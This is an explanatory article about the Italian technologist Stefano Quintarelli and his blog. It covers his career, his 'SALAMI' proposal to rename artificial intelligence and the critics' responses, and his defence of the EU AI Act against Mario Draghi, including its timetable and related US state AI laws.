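# Stefano Quintarelli's blog on AI and on Italian and European digital policy

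## Who is Stefano Quintarelli, and what kind of blog does he write?

Stefano Quintarelli is an Italian computer scientist and internet entrepreneur who sat in the Italian parliament from 2013 to 2018 and served on the European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence. He now works in venture capital. On his blog, blog.quintarelli.it, he quotes technology news and adds his own comments, usually in Italian. Readers abroad know the blog mainly for a November 2019 post proposing to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with the acronym SALAMI.

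Much of his commentary is about machine learning, in which programs learn rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are machine-learning systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### Career

Quintarelli studied computer science at the University of Milan. In 1989, while still a student, he founded MI.NE.R.S., an association that set up Italy's first independent email network, according to GARR's *Stefano Quintarelli* (2018), a speaker profile from the organisation that runs the Italian research network. In 1994 he started the internet provider I.NET. Leftloft's *Stefano Quintarelli* lists Marco Negri and Franco Groppi as his co-founders.

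Quintarelli worked at the internet provider I.NET from June 1994 to December 2006, according to his *Curriculum vitae* on the website of the Agency for Digital Italy, the government body that oversees the digitisation of public services. The CV describes I.NET as Italy's first commercial provider for professional customers. CEPS's *Stefano Quintarelli*, his staff page at the Brussels think tank where he is a senior adviser, describes it more broadly as the first Italian provider, and also as the country's first internet "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion. The company grew to about 450 people and €80 million in revenue, floated on the Milan stock exchange in 2000 and eventually became part of British Telecom.

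Rialto Ventures' *Il fondo “Rialto I” EuVECA (AVM Gestioni) esce allo scoperto* (2024), a press release from his present investment fund, puts I.NET's value when it went public at €1.9 billion, more than twenty times the €80 million. He had therefore seen a technology boom from the inside before he published a book on the AI bubble in 2026.

From January 2007 he invested in technology start-ups, and between July 2009 and April 2011 he also advised telecoms and media companies on strategy and regulation. He then ran the digital division of Il Sole 24 Ore, the publisher of Italy's main financial newspaper, from April 2011 to July 2012, according to his CV. Some biographies are unclear about this period. The GARR profile, for example, can be read as saying that he held the newspaper job from 2007 to 2012.

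He entered the Chamber of Deputies on 15 March 2013, as an independent on the list of Scelta Civica, a small centrist party, and stayed until the legislature ended in 2018. He sat on the transport and telecommunications committee, later led his party's members on the committee for EU policy, and ran its digital programme. His best-known bill concerned "device neutrality", the idea that the owner of a phone or computer should be free to choose what software runs on it. He proposed it in 2015 and the Chamber approved it, but it stalled before the final Senate vote in 2017. The GARR profile attributes this to lobbying by device makers and telecoms operators, but a speaker's profile is not a neutral source on why his own bill failed.

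In July 2014, while still a deputy, he became chair of the steering committee of the Agency for Digital Italy (AGID). A director general runs the agency, so the title "President of AGID" in his GARR profile overstates his role. He has since left the post, but his page at Nexa, an internet research centre at the Polytechnic of Turin where he is a trustee, still lists it as current.

Claims that Quintarelli created SPID also need care. SPID is Italy's public digital identity system, which gives people a single login for public services. CEPS calls him its creator and his fund calls him its inventor, but his CV on the website of the agency responsible for SPID doesn't mention the system. The CV dates from his time in parliament, when SPID was new or still in preparation, so the omission may mean very little. Still, the claim rests on biographies from organisations he works with. It seems safe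 to say that he was a leading promoter of SPID and held a senior advisory post at the agency, but it is harder to say how much of the system he designed.

### The High-Level Expert Group

Quintarelli's membership of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence is the appointment most directly relevant to his writing about AI. The European Commission set up this group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society in June 2018, mainly to write ethics guidelines for AI and to recommend policies and investments to the EU and its member states. The group was advisory and could not make law.

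It delivered the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A companion paper proposed a definition of AI. The *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* followed in June 2019. Its 33 recommendations included regulating AI in proportion to risk and banning its use to score individuals on a mass scale. Both ideas reappear in the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and the Act's preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines by name.

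CEPS and Nexa both confirm that Quintarelli was a member of the group, but neither attributes a particular passage or proposal to him. The group had 52 members, so it would be a mistake to read the guidelines as his work or to treat his later opinions as the group's. He did take part in the process that led to the AI Act, and he writes about the Act as someone with a stake in it. Within eight months of the group publishing its definition of artificial intelligence, he used the SALAMI post to ask people to stop using the term.

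### The blog and its readers

The blog was running by April 2012. On 18 April, Quintarelli (2012) signed off a short message to Nexa's mailing list, *digitale non è solo digitale*, with the addresses of the blog and of Il Sole 24 Ore. He added below them that he protected his correspondents' privacy by not using email from the big web portals. A reader who discussed a post from the same month, *Internet Bene Comune* ("The internet as a commons"), gave the site's name as "Quinta's weblog". Quinta is the nickname Quintarelli still uses online.

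Evidence about the blog's readership is anecdotal, but it suggests that readers work with technology or study it. In July 2018, Giacomo (2018) recommended a post on AI and politics to the Nexa list, particularly to developers and engineers. That October, the GARR conference billed Quintarelli as "Informatico & Blogger" (computer scientist and blogger) for a session on AI. On 24 November 2019, Quintarelli sent the Nexa list a link to his SALAMI post in a message titled *Let's forget the term AI* (Quintarelli, 2019).

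The posts also appear on social media. Quintarelli has an account on mastodon.uno, an Italian server of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that exchange messages. A service called Bridgy Fed copies the account to Bluesky, a separate social network, where followers receive the text of the post and the link. In his profile, Quintarelli (2025) describes himself as pro-euro, pro-vaccine, a believer in a round earth and a "sovranista europeo". The last phrase applies to Europe a word that Italian nationalists use for themselves. It fits the politics of the blog, which favours digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run essential digital services without depending on foreign suppliers.

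### What a post looks like

Quintarelli seems to write in bursts, as he gets through the day's reading. His feed for 4 to 9 December 2025 contains thirteen blog posts: one on Thursday, eight on Friday, none at the weekend, three on Monday and one on Tuesday. Seven of Friday's posts appeared within two and a half hours that afternoon.

Nine of the thirteen are clearly about AI or the companies that sell it. The other four cover a French region's move away from Microsoft software, the EU's fine on the social network X, employers' access to text messages on work phones, and Meta's hiring of an Apple designer.

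Quintarelli's posts hardly vary in format. He reuses the source's headline, adds a comment in Italian, pastes in a few paragraphs of the original and closes with a link. All thirteen excerpts are in English. They come from outlets such as Bloomberg, the *Washington Post*, the *Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review*, from two European Commission announcements, and in one case from a software company's publicity. Part of the blog's use to Italian readers is that Quintarelli reads the foreign press and selects items from it.

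His comments vary widely in length. He wrote one word, "Ecco" (roughly "there you go"), above an *IEEE Spectrum* article about running AI models on laptops (5 December). He wrote more than three hundred words on a *Bloomberg* report about new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (8 December), considering whether advertising could ever cover the cost of running a trained model each time someone uses it. That post refers to one from September about the same model, so regular readers can follow a subject over months.

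Quintarelli is usually sarcastic. When the *Washington Post* reported that American states were regulating AI in the workplace, he opened with "Carramba che sorpresa!", the title of an old Italian television show, to mock people who think only Europe makes such rules (8 December). He calls Elon Musk "elmo" throughout. But he treats some subjects seriously. When the *Guardian* reported that a quarter of teenagers had turned to chatbots for mental health support, he wrote that this worried him a great deal (9 December). He backed an Italian deputy's proposal to limit how long chatbots remember conversations with minors, and said that companies offering psychological support should carry the same responsibilities as professionals, though he added in brackets that they won't.

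A post of 5 December combines the two tones. *MIT Technology Review* had reported research in which politically biased chatbots swayed voters more than political advertisements did. Quintarelli wrote that this is what worries him, not "la superintelligenza generale spaziale carpiata" (roughly, "general space superintelligence in the pike position", as in diving). The joke reflects a view found in many of his posts, that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from what companies are doing with the technology now.

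Quintarelli writes quickly, and errors can get through. In his 5 December post about X, he puts the €120 million fine at 0.0003% of Musk's wealth, which would make Musk worth €40 trillion. He presumably meant 0.03%. An editor would have caught the mistake, though it doesn't change his point that the sum is trivial to Musk personally. The posts are best read as a well-informed person's first reactions, and their figures are worth checking before repeating them.

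Readers do reply to his posts. In his 8 December post on the French region, Quintarelli complained that Italian universities were giving up their own mail servers for Google and Microsoft. A Mastodon user replied that Cambridge had done the same, even though the mail-server program Exim came from there, and Quintarelli reposted the reply. The complaint was much the same as the one in the line under his emails thirteen years earlier.

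The thirteen posts come from a single week, and a busy week of AI news could easily have raised the share about AI. They are also a year old. His documented statements from 2026 were mostly made on stage and in the press. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale l' imprenditore Stefano Quintarelli* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a *Corriere del Veneto* article, describes him presenting his new book at the Pordenonelegge literary festival in September. It also lists several other appearances that month in which he called alarm about AI unjustified. These appearances show that his subject has stayed the same, but not how often he still posts or whether the blog's mix of topics has changed.

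### His interests

Quintarelli earns money in the field he comments on. He is a general partner of Rialto I, a venture capital fund that invests in young European technology companies that sell to other businesses. By June 2024 it had raised over €55 million towards a target of €100 million, some of it his own money. The fund's target sectors include "non-generative" AI, which classifies or predicts rather than producing text or images. Tech.eu's *European hardtech VC emerges with €55M and has already backed 8 investments* (2024) reported the same focus. Two of the companies it had backed by then, the security firm Keyless and the sports-tracking firm K-Sport, build their products on AI.

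Quintarelli doubts the business case for large language models and helps run a fund that says it looks elsewhere for investments. He may simply be investing according to his beliefs, but he also gains if other investors come to share his view. The fund's partners have not stayed out of the field entirely. Rialto Ventures lists Replit, which now sells an AI coding agent, among the earlier direct investments of its two general partners, without saying which of them made it.

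The fund also gives him a stake in European regulation, though it isn't obvious whether he gains more from complicated rules or simple ones. It promotes its team's knowledge of those rules as a service to the founders it backs, and that knowledge is worth more while the rules are complicated. But an investor in European start-ups would normally welcome lower compliance costs. His earlier roles may matter more, because when he defends European digital regulation he is partly defending work he took part in as a deputy and as a member of the expert group.

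He also sells books and courses. The Turin publisher Bollati Boringhieri published his *Capitalismo immateriale* and *Intelligenza artificiale*, as well as *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), which he wrote with Emil Abirascid (Filacchioni, 2026). He sits on the publisher's scientific committee. He promotes his work lightly and quite openly on the blog. In the DeepSeek post he recommends *Capitalismo immateriale* as "sempre molto attuale!" (still very topical), and in the post on chatbots and voters he mentions his courses in passing.

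Quintarelli's investments are easier to miss. In the post about Meta and the Apple designer (5 December), he regrets that the eyewear maker Luxottica partnered with Meta instead of building an open platform for smart glasses, and he points to the business applications that outside developers could have written for it. His fund invests in augmented and virtual reality, among other sectors. He lists his current job as "GP", for general partner, in his profile, but doesn't mention the fund in the post.

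## Why did he propose calling AI "SALAMI", and did the name help?

Quintarelli proposed the name because he thinks the word "intelligence" leads people to expect machines to have minds. SALAMI stands for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". Critics of AI took it up as a running joke, mostly after ChatGPT came out three years later. The name hasn't replaced "AI", which still appears in the titles of his own books.

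### The argument of the post

Quintarelli wrote the post in English, unlike most of his blog, which probably helped it reach more readers. *Critica di Chatgpt* (Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi, 2025), an Italian book about the chatbot, reprints its central passage. Quintarelli begins by arguing that the name "artificial intelligence" has an "implicit bias", because it encourages the idea, familiar from films, that machines could become conscious, have emotions, acquire a personality and finally develop a self superior to ours.

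He then argues that the machines extract correlations from data and use them to make predictions and do "a load of very useful things". Like calculators taking square roots, they can work at a scale and speed far beyond people. With some logic and randomness added, they can also behave in original ways. But in his view they don't understand what reality is. At best they imitate a model of reality, which is already a simplification, and this leaves them "two steps away from reality".

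The new name is meant to fit that description, and it is also a pun. *Salami* is the plural of the Italian *salame*, which, as Santangelo and colleagues point out, can also mean a naive person. Quintarelli's test is to replace "AI" with "SALAMI" in a question people ask about AI and see whether the question still sounds sensible. Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025), a newsletter, repeats three of his examples: whether SALAMI will develop some form of consciousness, whether it will have emotions, and "Can you possibly fall in love with a SALAMI?"

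Quintarelli claims in the post that the name "AI" misleads people and that the machines only handle correlations. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the second.

The history of the term "artificial intelligence" gives some support to Quintarelli's view of the name. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says it was a marketing term from its first use. She writes in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for their 1956 summer project that would tie together very different research problems and appeal to a funder, and that they also wanted to distance themselves from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

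The name may not be what makes people see minds in machines. Bender retells the story of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement back into a question. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversations with it. Bender argues that people make sense of language by reflexively imagining a mind behind it, even when a machine produced the text. If she is right, a new name might improve headlines and public debate, but it would do little for someone talking to a chatbot.

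### The test on two headlines

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Albania puts AI-created 'minister' in charge of public procurement". If SALAMI replaces AI in that headline, the word "minister" looks very odd, because a minister answers for decisions and software can't. Bender reaches much the same conclusion without the joke, arguing that either these decisions are purely mechanical and a program can make them, or they need judgement and the elected politicians are avoiding their job.

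Replacing "AI" with "SALAMI" doesn't settle every question in the story, though. Rama's stated aim was to avoid corruption, and a program might conceivably help with that, but somebody would have to look at the tenders to find out.

The other headline comes from the *MIT Technology Review* report on chatbots and voters that Quintarelli reposted in December 2025. Rewording it as "SALAMI sway voters more than advertisements" makes it sound silly but doesn't weaken the claim, which Quintarelli also took seriously. The claim is about an effect on voters and doesn't depend on what goes on inside the chatbot.

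### First replies in Turin

Members of the Nexa Center mailing list in Turin, where Quintarelli announced his post, were already familiar with complaints about the name "AI". In April 2019 a member had shared an article by Jeffrey Bigham, who wondered whether the hype would fade if people said "statistical pattern recognition" instead. Giacomo (2019), a regular on the list, thought "statistical function guess" would be more precise. Seven months later, Quintarelli mainly added the joke, and "SALAMI" is easier to remember than the earlier suggestions.

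Angelo Raffaele Meo, writing from a Polytechnic of Turin address, replied to Quintarelli's message within three hours with one word, "condivido" (I agree). The next day Lo Tauro (2019) thanked him and said she was working on new definitions in her own field.

The only substantial criticism among these early replies came from a supporter. Giacomo (2019) agreed with the proposal on 25 November but thought "learning" was still too human a word. He also objected to "algorithms", because the systems are real software, "bug inclusi" (bugs included). An algorithm is an abstract procedure, whereas software is written by a particular company and contains mistakes, so the distinction matters to anyone who wants to hold somebody responsible. He suggested that SALAMI stand instead for "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

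His version has the same problem, since "aiming" suggests a purpose just as "learning" suggests a pupil. It may be impossible to describe these systems without borrowing some human words, so it is more useful to ask which ones mislead. An Italian essay that the Institute of Network Cultures published in translation gives a sensible answer. Everyone knows that a machine that "writes" doesn't hold a pen, but most people don't know where the comparison stops when they hear that a machine "thinks". By that standard Giacomo was right about "learning", because few people outside the field could say how a program's learning differs from a child's. Quintarelli had kept the word in a name designed to avoid this confusion.

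### How the name spread

Quintarelli kept questioning the term "AI". In March 2020 he reposted an essay, *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020). *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* criticises belief in AI for overlooking human agency and points to the many Chinese workers who label data for algorithms. The name SALAMI has the same problem, since it also leaves those workers out. He still used the old term when he needed readers to find him, as the titles of his books show.

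The name reached a large English-speaking audience through Bender. Weil (2023) profiled her in *You Are Not a Parrot*, published in the *New York* magazine issue of 27 February to 12 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Weil wrote that Bender "remains particularly fond" of SALAMI. Axbom (2023) posted the passage on 2 March and called it his favourite part of the article.

On 9 March the writer Cory Doctorow recommended the name in Pluralistic's *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, suggesting it might help people who imagine a mind behind generated text. In the same post he complained that "machine learning" doesn't learn, though the L in SALAMI stands for "learning". The novelist Enge then passed the name on to his readers in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?*. In these passages Weil, Doctorow and Enge all credit an Italian politician without naming Quintarelli.

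A browser extension that credits Quintarelli replaces "AI" and "artificial intelligence" with SALAMI on web pages. Its developer last updated it on 18 April 2023, according to ExtLens, a catalogue of extensions that lists it under "fun".

Some academics in Italy have used the name seriously. Pievatolo (2024) used it throughout *Uomini, dati e SALAMI*, a talk at the University of Milan on 27 September 2024, as the ordinary word for AI in research. She argued, for example, that SALAMI amplify biases instead of correcting them. Santangelo and colleagues devoted a section of their 2025 book to the name and said that it deflates the hype. But their book grew out of discussions on the Nexa list, where Quintarelli first announced the name and which had 875 subscribers at the time, so it is weak evidence that the name had spread beyond the list.

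By 2025 Bender was treating SALAMI as one joke among several. In *The AI Con*, she and Alex Hanna invite readers to replace "AI" with "a ridiculous phrase", and they list SALAMI alongside "mathy maths" and "a racist pile of linear algebra". Her serious alternative is "automation", which she told a congressional hearing in October 2023 was a clearer term. Her encyclopedia article on the term "artificial intelligence", finished in January 2026, mentions neither SALAMI nor Quintarelli, even in its references.

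Even some people who like the name misstate what it stands for. Bender and Hanna write "Systemic" for "Systematic", and Santangelo and colleagues end it with "Machine Learning", which would spell SALAML. People seem to remember the name better than its definition. The term "AI" also remains in use despite its critics, whose shared frustration, Artzi (2025) observed in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, seems to do little to loosen its hold.

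### What critics object to

In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas on renaming AI, the philosopher David Gunkel objects that the name SALAMI is too narrow because it describes machine learning but not symbolic AI, where people write the rules by hand, or systems that combine the two. Quintarelli's own description, of devices that extract correlations from data, clearly excludes programs that apply hand-written rules, although one could argue that they also make "machine inferences". Gunkel would rather go back to "cybernetics", the science of communication and control. Its standard example is the thermostat, which regulates temperature without any concept of hot or cold, and people don't think of it as having feelings.

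Bender's article raises the opposite problem, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, match faces or produce text are separate systems, and a shared label makes them look like a single flexible machine. If she is right, any new umbrella term repeats the mistake, and it would be better to name the particular system. This seems to me the more damaging of the two objections, because it applies to any replacement, however well chosen.

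Neither objection addresses the test itself, which has a simpler weakness. A silly name makes any question sound silly. If we called dogs "sausages", the question "Do sausages feel pain?" would sound ridiculous, although dogs do feel pain. A new name can prompt people to ask what they meant by a claim, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

Like exaggerated praise, ridicule can mislead people about AI, because it can hide real abilities. Weil's profile included the question "Can this SALAMI write a novel?", and Doctorow repeated it. Doctorow also called chatbots as unreliable as the autocomplete on a 2018 phone. That comparison now looks wrong, because language models write working software and prove new theorems. A reader who had learned to laugh at the idea in 2023 would have been poorly prepared for either. Critics still use mocking names. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*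 (Horgan, 2026) describes a librarian asking Bender in April for a better term for "data centers". Bender couldn't think of one on the spot, so Horgan offered "Job-Annihilating Black Holes", which is funny but no more descriptive.

Quintarelli could fairly reply that his three questions from 2019 are about consciousness, emotions and love, not about what machines can do. In the same post, he grants that machines can far outperform people. Other people raised the question about the novel later. On this reading, the test only requires people who attribute an inner life to a machine to explain what they mean, and someone can apply it while fully accepting that the machine does its job well.

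He hasn't always kept to that limit. The post lists "overcoming human limitations" among the ideas that the name "AI" wrongly encourages, and that is at least partly a claim about performance. So is the claim of superintelligence, which he was still mocking in December 2025. A joke can't show whether such systems are coming, because that takes evidence about what they can do.

Even claims about inner life are sometimes more specific than the test allows for. Doppiozero, an Italian cultural magazine, reviewed a book about Pepper, a robot that researchers in Palermo have equipped with an "inner voice". As it works, Pepper generates an internal dialogue about its options and their consequences. Another model links this dialogue to simulated emotions, drawing on a theory by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. None of this shows that Pepper feels anything, but someone who asks whether this SALAMI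 has emotions can examine a specific design, and will learn more from that than from laughing at the question.

Quintarelli's test works worst on the question about falling in love, because that question is about people. A person can become attached to a chatbot whether or not it has any inner life. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with a program that only rearranged her sentences. The test makes such attachment sound absurd, although Quintarelli wrote seriously about teenagers who turn to chatbots for support.

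## What does the blog argue about AI rules in Europe and Italy?

Quintarelli argues that Europeans should be proud of their AI rules and that European companies trail American ones because they have less funding. He made this case in two short posts in December 2025, both aimed at Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president. Draghi had asked the EU to pause part of the AI Act. The EU has since delayed that part, citing mostly practical reasons.

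### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies must check and document these systems before selling them. The main duty at the third level is to let people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other software faces no new duties.

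A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and adds duties for those trained with the most computing power.

The duties start on different dates, and in July 2026 the EU moved several of those dates with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timetable below follows the law firm Cooley and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

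| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot and deepfake disclosure; the Commission's AI Office gains enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child abuse material; machine-readable labels for the output of older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk uses (originally August 2026) |
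| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The high-risk duties were delayed largely because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked two bodies to write the standards, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

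The omnibus also softened a few duties. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it, and most machinery now falls under its own safety law instead of the AI Act. But White & Case, another law firm, advises businesses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given the EU more time.

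### His defence of the rules

In a post of 8 December 2025, Quintarelli argues that rules can't explain Europe's lag in AI if Americans are adopting them too. He cites a *Washington Post* article about American states that regulate AI at work. California had just joined New York, Illinois and Colorado in doing so. He asks rhetorically whether it wasn't old Europe that had such rules, and whether they weren't supposed to be the cause of everything wrong with European AI.

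The dates weaken this argument. California's rules were new, and Colorado wasn't due to enforce its law until the following year. American companies had built their lead before most of these rules existed, so their success doesn't show that the rules are harmless. The rules are still evidence that people outside Brussels see the same problems and choose similar remedies.

In his post of 5 December, on attempts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI, Quintarelli writes that an absence of rules benefits the biggest companies, which are certainly not European. He asks why Draghi doesn't concentrate on letting banks, insurers and pension funds invest in innovation, because "then we really would change Europe". He wants Draghi to give examples of harm done by the AI Act, and doubts that Draghi knows what is in it. He also suspects two unnamed advisers of repeating requests from acquaintances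 across the Atlantic, but offers no evidence.

He doesn't explain how missing rules help large firms, but a post from the day before describes an example. The Commission had opened an antitrust investigation into Meta, which was barring companies whose main product is an AI service from using its WhatsApp tool for businesses. If a platform's owner can shut out rival chatbots, smaller companies need a regulator to protect their access. The example supports his argument, although it involves competition law rather than the AI Act.

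### Draghi's case

Draghi thinks regulation has the opposite effect. In his 2024 report to the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, he counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never occur. As a result, he argues, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply. He also gives an example of the kind Quintarelli asked for, citing the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing power threshold that some leading models had already passed.

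Draghi never proposed to repeal the AI Act, although Quintarelli wrote that Draghi would like to "cancellare" (scrap) it. In a September 2025 speech, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi said that the first bans had caused no major complications and that a code of practice had clarified what model developers must do. He wanted to pause only the stage covering high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks", and to judge models afterwards by what they can do and the risks they have shown.

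Draghi had also been recommending Quintarelli's main proposal for more than a year when Quintarelli criticised him for neglecting it. In a speech at the Polytechnic of Milan on 1 December 2025, four days before the post, Draghi called for pension and insurance funds to be free to invest in venture capital. He added that even scrapping every rule that had held back innovation wouldn't close the gap with the United States. The text appeared as *Perchè l'Europa deve investire sull'AI* (2025) ("Why Europe must invest in AI"). His 2024 report had suggested reviewing the capital rules for insurers for the same purpose.

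Quintarelli and Draghi disagree about why European companies raise so little money. Quintarelli treats the shortage of capital as the cause. Draghi argues in his report that it is partly a symptom, because companies facing 27 sets of national rules have poorer growth prospects and so need less money, and the most ambitious founders leave. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

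In Milan he cited research finding that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had cut venture capital investment in European technology by about a quarter. If that estimate is right, excessive rules help cause the shortage of money, so the two aren't competing explanations.

That evidence concerns the privacy law and the divided European market, though. It can't show the effects of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they hadn't started to apply and still haven't. Draghi also gives rules a modest role in explaining American strength in AI. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he attributes that strength mainly to the size of the big cloud companies, their partnerships with firms such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital.

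Other economists also doubt that lighter AI rules would do much. *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that weakening users' rights is unlikely to help European technology markets catch up with American ones. In *L'Europa regola l'IA, ma la competitività nasce altrove* (2025) ("Europe regulates AI, but competitiveness is born elsewhere"), the Italian economist Alessandra Bonfiglioli looks beyond both regulation and finance, stressing skills, digital networks, open markets and shared data. These writers support Quintarelli's view that AI rules are not the main obstacle, but not his claim that money is *the* problem.

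Who gains from regulation depends on the rule. Paperwork for a high-risk product costs a start-up a larger share of its income than it costs Microsoft, so Draghi has the better argument there. Duties that apply only to the largest models or platforms favour smaller companies.

### Three pieces of evidence

Quintarelli gives no source for his claim that the United States invests 20 times as much as the EU, and the ratio depends on what one counts. The 4 percent in TelecomTalk's *European Union Says Its AI Investment Is Only 4 Percent* would imply a ratio of 25, but it matches a comparison between €256 million from one EU innovation fund and about $6 billion from American research agencies. Draghi's report shows that the €256 million was for breakthrough technology in general, so the comparison doesn't measure AI investment.

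The gap in private funding is smaller. TelecomTalk puts venture capital for AI in 2023 at $68 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe, a ratio of between eight and nine to one. Draghi's report gives American companies 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6%, or about ten to one. Quintarelli may have been thinking of American cloud companies' heavy spending on data centres, which would widen the gap. His argument would still hold at ten to one, but 20 to one looks too high for start-up funding.

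His second piece of evidence is OpenAI's purchase of Neptune, a Polish company whose software helps researchers monitor models during training. He takes this as proof that Europe isn't far behind and that rules don't block anyone. OpenAI (2025) announced the deal on 3 December. Quintarelli put the price at about 500 million, without naming a currency. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) cites a report of less than $400 million, all in OpenAI stock.

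The sale fits his complaint that Europeans build good companies and then sell them to whoever has the most money, and it fits Draghi's complaint equally well. Bloomberg calls Neptune Warsaw-based, but Notes from Poland (2025) reports that it had already moved its headquarters to Palo Alto, California. We can learn almost nothing about the AI Act from the sale, because software for monitoring training runs isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, and the high-risk duties weren't in force anyway.

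The third is California, which Quintarelli says has passed a law similar to the European one. He doesn't name the law, but he probably meant SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 resembles the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but it has no equivalent of the Act's long list of high-risk uses, the part Draghi wanted to pause. The post of 8 December is a better answer to Draghi because the workplace rules it discusses are closer to that list, which also covers hiring software.

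### "Parlamento 3, Trump 0"

Quintarelli titled the 5 December post *Parliament 3, Trump 0*. By his count, Congress had rejected three attempts to stop American states from regulating AI. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), published the same day, reported two major defeats that year. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. In early December, Republican leaders in the House left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

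Opposition to the ban came from both parties. The *Hill* article that Quintarelli quotes names the Republican governors of Arkansas and Florida among the objectors, and Semafor described a fierce debate among Republicans, some of whom warned of federal overreach. Quintarelli presents the ban as something Trump's billionaire sponsors wanted. His excerpt also includes supporters' argument that companies would struggle with dozens of different state laws. He doesn't answer this argument, which is similar to Draghi's complaint about Europe's 27 national systems.

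Six days after the post, on 11 December, Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. A president can't repeal a state's law by decree, so the order relied on threats to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money, including broadband grants. The White House said it would spare laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat. The White House had gone back to Congress with a "national policy framework" that urged lawmakers to override state laws. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, issued her own framework, which differed from the White House's in important ways, according to S&P Global (2026). A bipartisan House draft then drew harsh criticism from both sides.

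The companies have shifted as well. In June Semafor reported that OpenAI was asking Congress to build on existing state laws, including a fairly strict one in Illinois that its rival Anthropic also supported. Illinois enacted that law in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Quintarelli got the number of rounds wrong and announced the win a week early, but a year later the states are still legislating, and his reading of the contest has held up quite well.

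### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission objected to the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, its opaque archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. Quintarelli's comment on the fine shows how he thinks Europe should enforce its digital rules against very large companies, though the case doesn't directly concern AI.

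Quintarelli argues for measuring the fine against Musk's fortune, because Musk runs X as a political amusement rather than a business. At the corrected figure of 0.03% of that fortune, the fine would be like €9 for a person with €30,000 in the bank.

Quintarelli then adds that the fine would be significant for a real business, like a €1,440 fine for someone earning €30,000 a year. That is 4.8% of income, so the comparison works only for the company, not its owner. It implies annual revenue of €2.5 billion, close to outside estimates for X, a private company that doesn't publish full accounts. The Digital Services Act caps such fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so the Commission's penalty was fairly heavy, even if the company's owner would hardly notice it.

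So the two comparisons are compatible. Together they show that a fine tied to turnover deters a company that wants to make money, but may not deter a very rich owner who values the platform for other reasons. But Quintarelli's evidence that Musk is such an owner is weak. He reasons that a real business would have obeyed the law, which isn't very hard to comply with, but many profitable companies break rules and treat the fines as a cost.

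### Email, chatbots and Italy's own law

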